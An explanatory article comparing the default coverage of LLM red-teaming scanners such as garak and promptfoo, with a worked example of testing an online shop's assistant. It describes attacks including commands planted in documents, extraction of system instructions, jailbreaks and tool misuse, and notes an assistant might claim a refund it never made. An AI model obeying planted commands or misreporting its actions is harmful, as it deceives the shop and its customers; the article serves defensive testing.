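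Red Hat's risk assessment always runs eight standard harm categories, and an organisation can add its own by describing them. In Red Hat's example, a fictional bank adds categories such as executive pay and debt renegotiation. Red Hat tells users to describe the prompts they want ("Prompts that seek advice on…") and to avoid negative wording, because a "do not" can stop the generator from writing those prompts. Promptfoo's sample policies, however, begin with "do not". A company that pastes the same rulebook into both tools could get good tests from one and few or none from the other, so it should check that the results include tests for each rule.

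A description can be wrong or out of date. If a developer gives the assistant access to email but doesn't update the description, the next scan may not try an attack by email. AgentBreaker can partly make up for this by asking the agent which tools it has, but it does so only if the user's file lists no tools, and the agent's answer may be incomplete.

### A customer-service assistant

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that reads the shop's policies and files that customers send. It has tools to look up orders, change delivery addresses and issue refunds.

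*Red teaming*, from the documentation of the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, lists threats that matter for agents, including prompt injection, data theft and excessive agency. Giskard's *Excessive Agency* describes another threat, in which a system lets a user reach specific records without checking permission for each one. For example, a customer might change one digit of an order number and get a stranger's address.

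The default scans cover these threats unevenly. The promptfoo column relies on the older published list of default plugins.

| Threat | garak's default scan | promptfoo's default plugins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A file contains hidden instructions | Sample documents with planted commands | No dedicated test |
| A customer reaches someone else's records | No dedicated test | Tests for leaks of personal data, but none of permission checks on individual records |
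| The assistant breaks the refund rules | None | Tests for unauthorised commitments, but not for this shop's rules |
| An attacker misuses a tool | An attempt to make the model repeat a database attack | General tests for excessive agency |
| The assistant reveals its instructions | Attempts to extract instructions | No dedicated test |
| The assistant invents an answer | General trick questions and invented software packages | General tests for invented facts |
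| A user elicits harmful content | Many tests, including stored jailbreaks | Many tests, with two adaptive jailbreak strategies |

Even the entries that look like matches are only partial matches. garak's document probes put a text, such as facts about the Eiffel Tower, directly into the prompt and plant a command in it. The detector then looks for a set phrase in the answer, such as a claim that the tower burned down in 2029. This is a relevant test of the underlying model, but it bypasses the part of the shop's system that opens files. Repeating a false sentence also does not show that the system would issue a refund.

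The probe for secret instructions has a similar limit because it sets the system prompt itself. By default, garak uses 50 system prompts from public collections. A good result suggests that the model can protect other applications' instructions, but the shop's own wording may be easier or harder to extract.

To test the tools, the shop could describe them in AgentBreaker's file and run the probe by name. With three tools and up to five attempts at each, the probe would launch at most 15 attacks. AgentBreaker scores success from its conversation with the agent, but the assistant might write "I can't refund that" after sending the money, or claim a refund it never made, so the shop has to check its payment records to know whether an attack worked. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, similarly calls PyRIT a "force multiplier" but not a full replacement for testing the whole agent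 system.

Promptfoo's setup instructions for coding agents, reproduced on the site SkillsMP, list which plugins suit each kind of application. Following them, the shop might choose two plugins for access to records (`bola` and `rbac`), two for documents (`indirect-prompt-injection` and `rag-poisoning`) and two for tools (`excessive-agency` and `sql-injection`). It could add one policy on refunds and another on other customers' data. The total of eight plugins is more than the two to five recommended for a first scan. With five tests each and one multi-turn strategy, promptfoo's formula gives 5 × 8 × (1 + 1) = 80 tests. Running them for both logged-in customers and strangers makes 160, less than a third of the estimated 510 in the default scan. The tailored scan would cover the shop's main threats better but leave out most of the harmful-content tests.

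### A truthful coverage statement

If the shop had run only garak's default and found nothing, it could truthfully write "garak found no vulnerabilities". A more useful statement would read something like this:

> The team scanned a test copy of the assistant with garak 0.18.0 at its default settings, which run only the active probes, try each prompt five times and use only the primary detectors. The scan included known jailbreaks, disguised text and sample documents with planted commands, and the detectors flagged no successful attacks. It did not test whether customers can reach each other's records, whether the assistant follows the refund rules, or whether an attacker can misuse its three tools. Nobody has checked the detectors' results by hand. The appendix lists every probe in this version and marks those that ran.

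garak already has most of the information for this in its run log, which is how garak's maintainers say an auditor can tell what a test used. The omissions take more work, because the auditor has to compare the log with the list of probes in the same version. garak could make that comparison itself without sending any more requests. But it can't know that the shop cares about refunds unless somebody tells it, so a person, or a tool with a description of the application, has to write the third sentence.

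A complete list of omissions could go unread, as long lists of code warnings often do. NVIDIA's default scan omits 92 probes. Keeping only those in tiers 1 and 2 with no counterpart in the scan would cut the list to 18, which is short enough to read, but filtering by tier would also hide tests that matter only in some contexts. For the shop, it would be better to sort the omissions by threat, with untested threats first, and put the full list in an appendix. garak's maintainers already hide relative scores on the command line by default because these "may be too much info" for someone who hasn't seen a few runs. It is unknown whether people would act on a short list of untested threats, but a scanner's maintainers could find out by showing it to half of their users.

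### Comparing results over time

Improving a default also changes what a score means. garak's maintainers want to keep their reference models recent, but they recognise that updating them very often would make runs hard to compare.

Inspect Evals, the library of community tests, flags such changes by giving each test a version such as 3-A. *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains that the number goes up when a change could affect scores, and the letter changes when only the way of starting the test is different. In an illustration with made-up scores, GPT-4o gets 0.909 on version 3 of a test, and GPT-5 gets 0.955 on version 4, which allows more time. GPT-4o gets 0.920 on version 4, so about a quarter of GPT-5's apparent lead came from the change in the test, although differences this small could also be noise.

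Users can restore a fair comparison by testing the old model with the new scanner version, or the new model with the old version. Either way, they have to run tests again, which can be expensive. If they keep the old version, they also miss later fixes and additions.

A scanner could number its default in the same way, so that a report would name "default 4" instead of "default". Users of NVIDIA's Auditor could then see that its default had changed between releases. Garak gives separate results for each probe, so a team can also compare two scans without a full rerun. It can compare the probes that ran in both, provided their prompts, detectors and settings haven't changed, and report the new probes separately. The overall scores would still not be comparable, but the team could add tests and still track its results on the old ones.
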